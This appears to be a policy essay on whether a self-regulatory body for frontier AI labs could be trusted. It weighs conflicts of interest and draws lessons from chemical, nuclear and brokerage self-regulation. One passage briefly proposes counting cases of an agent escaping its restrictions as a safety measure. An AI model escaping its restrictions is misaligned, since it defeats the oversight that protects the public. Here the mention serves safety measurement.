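Bengio wants the voluntary rules to become compulsory, which is the change Sacks fears. Unless Congress sets a date or a triggering event for that change, the labs that gain most from cutting their tests can stay outside the industry body and lobby to keep its rules voluntary.

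## The conflict-of-interest objection

An SRO would use its members' knowledge and money to write safety rules that affect those members' profits. Critics expect this conflict of interest to make the rules too weak. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Members gain from lenient rules.
2. Most of the harm from leniency falls on other people.
3. Members control the body's money, staff or votes.
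4. So the body's rules will be more lenient than the public would choose.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. But each premise of the objection has exceptions, and a believable threat of government action can change what members find profitable.

### What members gain from lenient rules

An easy test lets a lab launch its model sooner and spend less on safeguards. The lab also gains from weak penalties. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. An AI lab could make the same calculation with much larger sums.

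Leniency can cost a lab money if customers stop trusting its models. A bank that doubts an industry test could run its own or buy from someone else. But an industry body can weaken this pressure. In *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) compare how reputational penalties from customers and investigations deter firms from cheating. They find that the threat of SRO investigations can crowd out reputational penalties, leaving members better off and customers worse off. A SAFA certificate could have the same effect if it persuaded banks to stop testing models themselves.

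A lab that already tests thoroughly may want strict rules to slow its rivals, but to pass them it would need the votes of labs that would have to change their practices.

### Who pays for an accident

Suppose an SRO is choosing between a strict and a lenient pass mark for a biological test. The lenient mark would save members a total of $2 billion, mostly through earlier launches, but would add one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The public should prefer the strict mark, because it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm (1% of $500 billion) at a cost of $2 billion.

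Members would compare the $2 billion with their own expected losses. If they bore 10 percent of the damage, an accident would cost them $50 billion, and the extra risk would cost them $0.5 billion on average. They would choose the lenient mark and expect to gain $1.5 billion. They would choose the strict one only if they bore more than 40 percent of the damage.

An accident might also lead the government to shut the industry down. If a shutdown cost members another $200 billion, their expected loss would rise to $2.5 billion and the strict mark would be worth its cost.

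| What members would lose in an accident | Expected loss from leniency | Saving from leniency | Members' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the damage ($50 billion) | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | Lenient |
| 40% of the damage ($200 billion) | $2 billion | $2 billion | Indifferent |
| 10% of the damage and a shutdown ($250 billion) | $2.5 billion | $2 billion | Strict |

American nuclear operators have had a similar reason for caution since Three Mile Island, because an accident at one plant could close the others. AI labs may be less sure that an accident would shut them down. In the example, members would choose the strict mark only if they thought an accident was more than 75 percent likely to cause a shutdown. A government that relied on AI for its economy or its armed forces might hesitate to order one, and investigators might never trace an engineered virus to a particular model. The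 executives who chose the lenient mark would also see the savings within months, while the accident might happen years after they had left.

Labs also have a reason to hide near misses if they fear that reporting them could lead to a shutdown. Altman told a conference in September that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). That fear would make such a culture harder to build.

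Developers bear more of the harm from everyday faults, because customers who get bad answers from a model can cancel their subscriptions. An industry body is therefore easier to trust on reliability than on biological weapons, where most of the victims would never have been customers.

### How members could influence the body

People disagree about how much control members have even over FINRA. In 2015 Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA was "not self-regulation after all". But Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Both could have a point, since members can influence a body without formally running it.

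The most obvious way for members to influence a self-regulatory body is through its funding. If three labs paid equal shares of a voluntary body's budget, any of them could cut it by a third by leaving. A compulsory fee prevents that threat, but members who vote on the budget can still keep it too small for thorough testing. Hiring an outside enforcer does not solve this problem. *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges* (Reiffen and Robe, 2008) discusses the worry that an exchange could contract out its enforcement and then underfund it.

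An independent majority could outvote the members who hold board seats, but the independent directors would still depend on other people to explain their options. If a technical committee of lab employees proposed limits of 8, 10 or 12 percentage points for the biological trial, the board might never consider 5.

Those committee members might be on loan from the labs, as Thomas proposes. A researcher on loan may know that a strict test would delay a model their colleagues have spent a year building. The lab will also decide the researcher's pay and promotion when they return, and the researcher may own shares in it.

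Permanent staff do not have an employer to return to, but they may hope for a job at a lab later. A tester who expects to apply to Google next year may not want to antagonise the company. The hope of a job can also make testers more thorough, because finding serious faults shows skill that labs want to hire. Government testers have the same career options.

The labs also control much of the evidence and can choose which test results to leave out of a report. Even a body with independent funding, directors and staff could approve a dangerous model if it never saw the worst results. A government agency would have the same problem unless it had a legal right to see them.

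### How a government threat changes the result

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, use a mathematical model to study how strictly an SRO would enforce rules against fraud. In the model, a broker invests a customer's money. The customer cannot see how the investment performs, so a dishonest broker can falsely report a bad result and keep the difference. The SRO can pay to investigate and can punish a broker who lied. It decides in advance how often to investigate, so as to maximise its members' profits.

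If the SRO rarely investigates, punishment does little to deter fraud, so customers have to give brokers a reason to be honest by promising them a large share of any good result. Lax enforcement therefore raises every broker's income, even though brokers compete. The SRO still investigates sometimes, because some customers would take their money elsewhere if brokers became too expensive.

The model then adds a government that wants customers to do as well as possible. The government sees how often the SRO investigates and can add its own investigations, which cost more because it has less access to information. Customers bear this cost, so more of them stay away, which hurts the brokers. The SRO therefore does best by investigating just often enough that the government has no reason to step in.

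Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) quantify this in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*. In their main version, an investment returns 200 25% of the time and 20 otherwise. An investigation costs the SRO 10 and the government 40.

| Share of bad reports the SRO investigates | What the government does | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Cannot step in | 17 | 7 |
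| 32% | Investigates another 32% | 10 | 9 |
| 67% | Nothing | 11 | 13 |

Left alone, the SRO would investigate 32 percent of bad reports. If the government can step in, investigating 67 percent gets the SRO's members slightly more, 11 instead of 10. Customers get almost twice as much as they would if the government couldn't step in.

Van Koten and Ortmann tested this prediction in a Prague laboratory in 2011, with 168 people playing either the SRO or the government for ten rounds. In the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11 percent expected from random choices. Those playing the government usually chose their best response, while those playing the SRO made more mistakes. These results modestly support the theory. However, the experimenters showed players the payoff from every combination of choices, whereas a real SRO has to guess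 what the government will do.

The threat makes the SRO only as strict as the government would be on its own. If government investigations cost 55 instead of 40, the government acting alone would investigate only 54 percent of bad reports, so the SRO could stop at 54 percent too. An AI body supervised by an agency with few engineers could similarly get away with easier tests.

The government also has to be willing to act. On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Labs that believed he meant it would expect little interference. In the main version of the model, an SRO that faces no threat from the government goes back to investigating 32 percent.

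Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI badly. It assumes that the government knows how strict the SRO is, but officials may struggle to judge how hard an AI test is to pass. It also assumes that customers can protect themselves by refusing to invest, which limits how lax the SRO can be. Someone who has never used AI cannot protect themselves this way from a virus designed with its help, so without a government threat, an AI body could be even more lenient than the model predicts.

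A government agency may not choose what the public wants either. *Allocating Law-Making Powers*, another theoretical comparison, finds that inefficient government regulation occurs more often than inefficient self-regulation. Self-regulation does relatively better when politics is populist or polarised, which describes the United States in 2026 fairly well. This is a reason to compare an SRO's rules with those a real agency would write, though it does not show that the SRO's rules would be strict enough.

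### Rules that are too strict for newcomers

Established labs could also make rules too strict when the burden falls mainly on others. Suppose a compulsory test costs $50 million. A lab with an annual budget of $10 billion would spend 0.5 percent of it on the test, while a newcomer with $500 million would spend 10 percent.

Some rules would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who could not withdraw a released model if it failed a later test. That danger may justify such a rule, but a company that keeps its own models closed would also benefit from voting for it, because the rule would remove a competitor.

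An SRO's rules can burden newcomers while doing very little to protect the public. For example, an SRO could require a trial with thousands of volunteers, which newcomers would struggle to pay for, but set a pass mark that every established lab's model already meets.

In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, its chief executive, Gomez, explains the charge that the big labs want a "cartel". He objects that they are asking for exceptions from competition law as well as a say in the rules. He compares them to European carmakers, who lobbied for such an exception in 1985 by arguing that manufacturers should control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex and safety-critical.

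Gomez's other example is the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC recognised three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but it published no criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. The SEC later approved a few more agencies, but mergers eliminated them, and by 2000 there were again only three. The three then gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and those ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

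The rating agencies were both protected from newcomers and lenient towards the firms that paid them, so the example supports both complaints about an AI body. It also casts doubt on the assumption that a certifier will be accurate because its business depends on its reputation. *Intermediaries Revisited* (Barnett, 2011) questions the same assumption. But a bond issuer could choose whichever agency offered the best rating, which a lab could not do if it had to belong to a single SRO.

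Letting newcomers set up their own body could bring that problem back. *Competition among Exchanges and Enforcement Policy* models two stock exchanges that police their own brokers while competing for trade. When investors cannot tell how well each exchange monitors its brokers, competition pushes both towards weaker enforcement. Developers with no say in SAFA might get fairer treatment from a rival body, but the two bodies might then compete for members by making their tests easier.

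Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument. Cohere, which is worth about $20 billion, competes with the American labs for customers such as banks and defence ministries. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports another of his warnings, which would also help Cohere sell to governments wary of American suppliers. His interest is a reason to check his examples, though it does not make him wrong about the labs.

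In reply, Hassabis proposes exempting smaller models and giving open-source developers seats on the board. Thomas thinks testing is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

These are good answers for a university or a small startup, but they are less reassuring for a developer catching up with the leaders. In July, for example, the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. A model that capable should face the same safety tests as theirs. But Moonshot would then have to pass tests that its main competitors helped write, and it might not have had a vote on them.

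### The critics and the labs' answers

Many critics of the 2026 plans want a law. Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026) reports that Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called on Congress in late September to go beyond self-regulation and legislate. Constantin's *Bill Gates warns AI could cause a billion deaths* (2026), published two days before the Reuters story, covers his warning about the possible scale of a disaster. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so Gates is unlikely to be motivated by commercial rivalry.

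Senator Bernie Sanders said tech leaders could not be trusted to keep their promises and called for "binding international safety rules". Stan reports that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and former British deputy prime minister, also criticised the labs' self-policing at a conference in Amsterdam.

Tom Wheeler's criticism is notable because he had supported a government-supervised industry process in 2024. In September 2026, he argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that labs need to make decisions in the public interest. The two positions are consistent because SAFA would not have a government supervisor.

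Yoshua Bengio accepts a voluntary start if there is a clear route to compulsory rules, but he also wants independent auditors to check whether companies have met the body's standards. Audits would make it harder for a lab to misreport its results. They would not help if the standard were too weak, because an auditor could correctly certify that a dangerous model had met it.

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026) prefers standard-setting and auditing that are independent of both the White House and the labs to a regulator that the president controls. That would avoid one source of political pressure, but somebody would still have to choose the independent experts and pay them.

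In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the companies' voluntary September agreement with the White House is in many ways a positive step, but other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The labs' most direct answer to the conflict of interest is Hassabis's proposal for a board with an independent majority. SAFA's planners had not announced a board by late September, so it was unclear whether most of its members would be independent.

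Altman mainly addresses the fear that competition will lead labs to neglect safety. He told the September conference that coordination could "make sure we have enough time to do this safely", and a week later he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. Coordination could ease that competition, but labs would still profit from lenient rules. They might find it easier to agree on a weak test than to compete to have the best one.

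### Good faith and disclosure

Altman also said that people get "very scared" at any suggestion that some in the industry might not do the right thing. Many people at the labs probably do want to do the right thing, but they can still have a conflict of interest, because setting a pass mark involves uncertain judgements that a person's interests can influence without their noticing.

In the earlier example, members facing a shutdown would choose the strict pass mark if they thought leniency added one percentage point to the chance of an accident, because their expected loss of $2.5 billion would exceed the $2 billion they would save. If they honestly put the figure at 0.7 points, the expected loss would fall to $1.75 billion and they would choose the lenient mark. A little optimism would be enough to change the decision, and no test can measure the chance of a catastrophe that precisely.

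The people who stay at a lab may also be more optimistic than those who leave. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that the labs were "gambling with our lives". If the most worried researchers resign, the ones left to serve on an SRO's committees will tend to think the risks are manageable.

Disclosure helps outsiders see where bias might come from. An SRO could publish its directors' shareholdings, its members' fees and the names of the lab employees who drafted each test. Readers would then know that people with a stake in a 10-point limit had helped set it, but they could not tell how far to adjust for bias without knowing what limit disinterested experts would have chosen. Some directors might also feel freer to argue for their companies once they had declared their interests.

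Publishing the evidence would help more. An outside statistician could use the raw results of the biological trial to recalculate the uncertainty and show how many models would have failed under a stricter rule. A record of the votes would show whether the independent directors had wanted a stricter rule.

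## Industry bodies with no government supervisor

Chemical companies and nuclear plant operators have run voluntary bodies for decades, and AI labs have had one since 2023. None of these bodies has a government supervisor that approves its rules, although public agencies regulate chemical and nuclear plants directly.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also damaged American chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant, because most of the public did not distinguish between companies. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

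The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. The waste code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

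Since 1987, American law has required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not they belong to a trade association. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used these reports to test Responsible Care by comparing its members with other chemical companies. The sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

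King and Lenox added up each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, giving more weight to the more toxic ones. They compared the total with the amount they would expect from a plant of that size in the same line of business. Then they measured how much each company improved from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 a year on the study's scale, about a ninth of the standard deviation (the typical spread) in companies' yearly improvement. A second measure, the percentage change in total emissions, showed a similar pattern. After 1990, non-members' average yearly cut was about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' was about 2 points larger.

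The evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement is weaker than it appears from these figures. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in the first measure was no longer statistically significant. That check was weak, however, because few companies joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. It is safer to conclude that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other companies.

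One reason may be that the dirtiest companies had the most to gain from joining, since membership let them share the reputation of cleaner ones. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The association could have cited that fall as proof of success, and only the comparison with non-members shows why that would have been wrong.

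Economists later corrected more thoroughly for the kind of company that joins. They estimate that from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent, a worse result than King and Lenox found. But they also estimate that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. Companies may have focused on avoiding their own losses, since an explosion wrecks the owner's plant while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI body would do more to prevent the theft of a lab's models than their misuse to harm others.

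#### Outside certification

By 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of Responsible Care's original requirements, up from 13 percent in 1988, so membership no longer did much to distinguish a company from its competitors. The association decided to require outside audits. According to a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the audit system started in 2005 and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certificates every three years.

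The auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental and safety goals and reviewing its progress. They do not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals can pass.

In the 2019 version of the study, Vidovic and colleagues compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change. Certification had no statistically significant effect on emissions across 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but neither supports the idea that audits fixed the programme.

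King is more optimistic. He writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that the association responded constructively to his research and that its reforms seem to have helped. He cites a 2005 paper he co-wrote, which found that members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That paper came out the year certification began, whereas the two later studies follow plants until 2010 and measure emissions and accidents directly.

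The American Chemistry Council's own *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall since 2017 in the most serious category of process safety events, such as leaks and fires. It gives no figures for non-members, so the fall could reflect better equipment or stricter regulation across the industry.

Some of the 2026 plans for AI rely on similar audits. Under Google's proposal, for instance, an auditor could at first check only whether a lab had followed its own safety framework. The chemical industry's experience suggests that these checks will do little for safety unless the framework sets strict limits.

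### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The best-known account of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than 100 interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a transformation afterwards, in which INPO was a powerful force. The title refers to each operator's risk of losing its business because of an accident at another operator's plant.

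INPO sends teams to inspect plants and gives each plant a numerical rating, which it does not publish. Devanney, who writes an opinion blog on nuclear power, attributes much of INPO's success to its inspectors, who are experienced plant operators and know where to look for problems.

The plant's chief executive receives the findings in person. Claims Journal (2010) reports that the industry's chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where they have to answer for any of their plants that perform poorly. The head of American Electric Power, which owned dozens of power stations, told the publication that he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but was less sure about one of his coal plants. Executives will find it harder to ignore criticism from peers, whose own plants are at risk, than a letter from an inspector.

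A bad rating also costs a plant money, because the industry's collective insurer considers the rating when it sets premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary mainly in theory. The Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, strengthens the link between plants by requiring the owners of other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the affected plant's insurance covers.

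INPO can go further when a plant fails to improve. World Nuclear News, an industry publication, reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems. INPO can also report its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox note that it had done so twice by the time of their study, and that in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to close.

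INPO's board consists entirely of nuclear executives, so it would fail most of the independence tests that critics want an AI body to pass. Its members' interests may make up for this, because an executive who goes easy on a badly run plant risks paying for an accident there and having their own plants shut down in the public reaction. An AI body could have a more independent board than INPO and still write weaker rules if its members had less to fear from each other's accidents.

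#### How much credit INPO deserves

Some performance figures fit Rees's account. In 2008, people monitored at American nuclear plants received an average radiation dose of about 0.08 rem, down from roughly 0.26 rem two decades earlier. But every American nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also regulated the plants throughout. It keeps resident inspectors at every plant, and by 2009 most plants received the equivalent of at least three full-time federal inspectors. A fall in radiation doses or accidents could therefore have come from the commission's rules, INPO's pressure or both. Operators also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing during an unplanned shutdown.

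In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the federal inspectors had caught the corrosion in time.

Rees himself points to conditions that other industries may lack. As King and Lenox summarise his argument, INPO had few members, government regulation limited competition between them, and the commission stood behind the institute as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Most utilities in the 1980s sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. An AI lab that delayed a model might lose customers this way.

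James Ellis, a former head of INPO, took up the same problem in a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. In its subtitle, he asked why self-regulation works in nuclear power and "Why Can't It Be Replicated?" By then, 97 planned plants had been cancelled and the industry had lost billions of dollars, so its executives already understood that it could collapse.

### The Frontier Model Forum

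Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, gives the Forum three main jobs: identifying good safety practices, supporting research, including a shared library of tests, and helping companies and governments exchange information about risks. The Forum has since published technical reports on how companies can put their safety frameworks into practice.

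Sharing warnings and tests can be useful even without enforcement, because labs gain by cooperating. A lab that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn the others, and a shared test saves each lab from inventing its own.

The announcement gives the forum no power to inspect a member, rate its safety, fine it or delay its models. In some ways the forum asks less of its members than Responsible Care did, since the chemical association prescribed a long list of practices and made companies report on them every year. Labs can also choose not to join, and xAI was not a member as of April 2026.

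### What companies did about their 2023 promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including the forum's founders, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that the 16 companies had kept these commitments.

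The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They checked each indicator against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about three quarters of them. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had had the least time to act. A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise without getting credit.

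Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues report an average score of 17 percent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The average in their detailed results is 23 percent, because they give Palantir full marks in the tables but zero in the text.

Even the lower figure shows only how little outsiders could learn about whether the companies had kept this promise. Their security may have been better than the figure suggests. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise barely applied to them, and describing defences in detail could help an attacker.

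The table compares the average scores of the forum's six members with those of the other ten companies, calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Commitment | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 100% | 88% |
| Sharing information about risks | 83% | 35% |
| Public reporting | 81% | 54% |
| Research on risks to society | 75% | 43% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 75% | 10% |
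| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 67% | 17% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 50% | 27% |
| Protecting model weights | 44% | 0% or 10%, depending on Palantir |

The scores for marking AI-generated content are high partly because companies that made no audio or images got credit automatically. Some other promises were too vague to test properly. For example, the companies had agreed to "protect children" without saying how. Meta earned that point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

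Only Google and Inflection published adequate evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. This is a poor sign for the 2026 Joint Commitment, in which companies again promised to give oversight staff enough power.

#### Did the forum improve its members' conduct?

All six forum members scored at least 60 percent overall, and they averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The forum admits only companies that develop frontier models and already show a "strong commitment" to safety, so its members might have scored higher than the others even if the forum had not changed their behaviour.

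All six members also had a head start, because they were among the seven companies that signed the commitments in the first round. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, but one company is too few to separate the effect of membership from the effect of signing early. The members also include some of the world's largest technology companies, which have more staff to write the public documents that earned points.

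Membership also counted directly towards the score. One indicator was for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues awarded it largely to companies in the forum. Removing it would narrow the gap between the two groups only from 34 points to 32, so the kind of company that joins is a much more likely explanation for the gap.

A better test would follow the same companies over time. Amazon and Meta joined ten months after the founders, so researchers could check whether their practices improved more after May 2024 than those of similar companies that stayed out. King and Lenox could make this kind of comparison for chemicals because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. AI companies have no comparable duty to report test results or accidents in a standard form, and the White House created no system to check the 2023 promises.

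### The labs' other promises

Anthropic made its promises easier to check than most companies did. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where it listed its voluntary commitments and what it had done about each. But by April 2026 it had dropped its safety guarantee for new releases, arguing that one lab's promise made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

That is a reasonable account of the pressure on a single lab, and Anthropic was open about the change. It also shows the weakness of the original promise, because Anthropic decided it could not hold back while its competitors were racing, which is when the public most needs a lab to do so.

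OpenAI's record on reporting accidents is also mixed. The Australian government did not hear about the June 2026 Medicare breach until September, the same month Altman called for a culture of transparent reporting. The 2023 commitments would not have helped Australia, because the companies made them to the White House and agreed only to "work toward" sharing information about risks. The forum's founding announcement mentions sharing information with governments but sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

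### Why the nuclear institute did better

The contrast between INPO and Responsible Care suggests that a voluntary body works best when somebody with power over its members can see how well each one performs, when an accident at one member harms all the others, and when a public regulator is ready to act.

#### Visible performance

Public disclosure was not enough in the chemical industry. Anyone could look up a plant's emissions, but the association did not use them to decide who could remain a member. INPO keeps its ratings from the public, but the chief executives and the insurer see them and can put pressure on a badly run plant. That secrecy may make operators more candid with inspectors, but it also means the public has to rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to notice if INPO becomes too lenient.

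AI labs would need a performance measure that their peers could compare. They might count the times an agent escaped its restrictions, or the serious faults that outside testers found before a release. A simple count would reward labs that did not look hard for problems, so inspectors would also need to check how each lab searched for them.

#### A shared penalty

An accident at one chemical company hurt the others mainly through public opinion. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. Nuclear operators, by contrast, cannot avoid an insurance payment or an order to close by persuading the public.

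AI labs are somewhere in between. A catastrophe could lead the government to shut down the whole industry, though labs may doubt it would do so. After a smaller accident, customers might move to a competitor, so competitors would have little reason to help prevent it.

A shared insurance fund could bring AI closer to the nuclear model. Suppose a dozen labs each had to pay $1 billion if any one of them caused a catastrophe. A lab that thought a rival's new model had a 2 percent chance of causing one would face an expected loss of $20 million, and would have good reason to want the model inspected. The fund's $12 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from a major disaster, so its main value would be to make labs care about each other's safety. It would work only if labs could not leave to avoid paying.

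#### A regulator in reserve

King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" may have to impose the penalties, because members have reasons to spare one another and competition law limits how far they can punish a rival. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was that outsider for INPO. SAFA would not have one, because in late 2026 no American agency had a general power to block an unsafe AI model.

Offshore drilling shows what can happen when a regulator relies on the industry to write safety standards. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil trade association and the industry's chief lobbyist, wrote standards that the Interior Department adopted as federal rules. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, an industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest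 common denominator", which almost any company could meet. Federal rules did not cover some of the most critical decisions made on the rig, including how to test the cement that sealed the well.

For years the petroleum institute had also resisted a federal plan to make each company show that it had a complete safety management system. Britain had adopted this approach almost two decades earlier. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones, though many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed the difference to safety cultures and regulatory systems rather than to any inherent danger in drilling.

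The commission still recommended that oil companies create a "self-policing" body like INPO to supplement government regulation, according to *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for the British rail industry.

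## Industry bodies under a government supervisor

The arrangement that Google and Thomas propose for AI has its longest record among American stockbrokers, who have regulated themselves under the SEC since 1939. Power companies have had binding rules under a similar system since 2007. Both records include serious failures, several of which the supervisor could have acted on years earlier.

### The missing odd eighths

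In the early 1990s, American share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On the Nasdaq stock market, dealers called market makers quoted one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, was a cost to investors and income for dealers. The average stock had 11 market makers, and competition between them should have kept its spread narrow.

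*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Quoting in quarters kept the spread at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them straight away would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which suggested that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

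Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On the second day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Apple's dealers did the same on the next trading day. The cost of dealing in these shares had not halved in a day, so it probably explained little of the old spreads.

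Some economists doubted that the dealers had colluded. Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, pointed to preference trading, in which a broker sends its customers' orders to a favoured dealer who matches the best price on the market. A dealer who offers a better price may then win little extra business, so dealers have little reason to offer one.

Preference trading may explain why dealers had little reason to compete on price, but it does not explain why they punished those who did, as an SEC investigation found. SEC staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded phone calls and questioned traders, who described harassing calls made to dealers who broke the convention. Some dealers refused to trade with offenders. The same firms used odd and even eighths almost equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices did not affect what the public paid.

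The Justice Department found no express agreement among all the dealers. Senior traders had taught the convention to junior ones, who described it as an "ethic" or a tradition. A dozen AI labs could develop a shared habit of lenient testing in the same way, without anyone proposing it.

### What the brokers' own regulator knew

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, owned and regulated Nasdaq. In its 1996 report, the SEC concluded that the NASD knew enough by 1990 to investigate the pricing convention. In June 1990, the NASD's trading committee discussed the practice with NASD lawyers and market surveillance staff present, and decided to leave the matter to a dealers' trade association.

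In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo about the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads, and recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The NASD's top managers received the memo but did not investigate. When the academic study appeared two years later, the NASD publicly denied its conclusions and paid for research to discredit them.

The NASD worried about wide spreads mainly because they might lead companies to move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange, rather than because they might involve a breach of the law.

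Its structure made this easy. Member firms held a majority on the board, and market makers dominated the committee that proposed trading rules. Local committees of members decided whether staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged it. They also decided which firms could join.

The NASD was strict with firms that market makers disliked. Some brokers traded heavily through an automatic system for small orders, which obliged market makers to trade at their quoted prices. The NASD set up a phone line for complaints about misuse of the system and ran special examinations of these brokers. Its committees in New York delayed applications from newcomers likely to trade the same way and restricted many of them.

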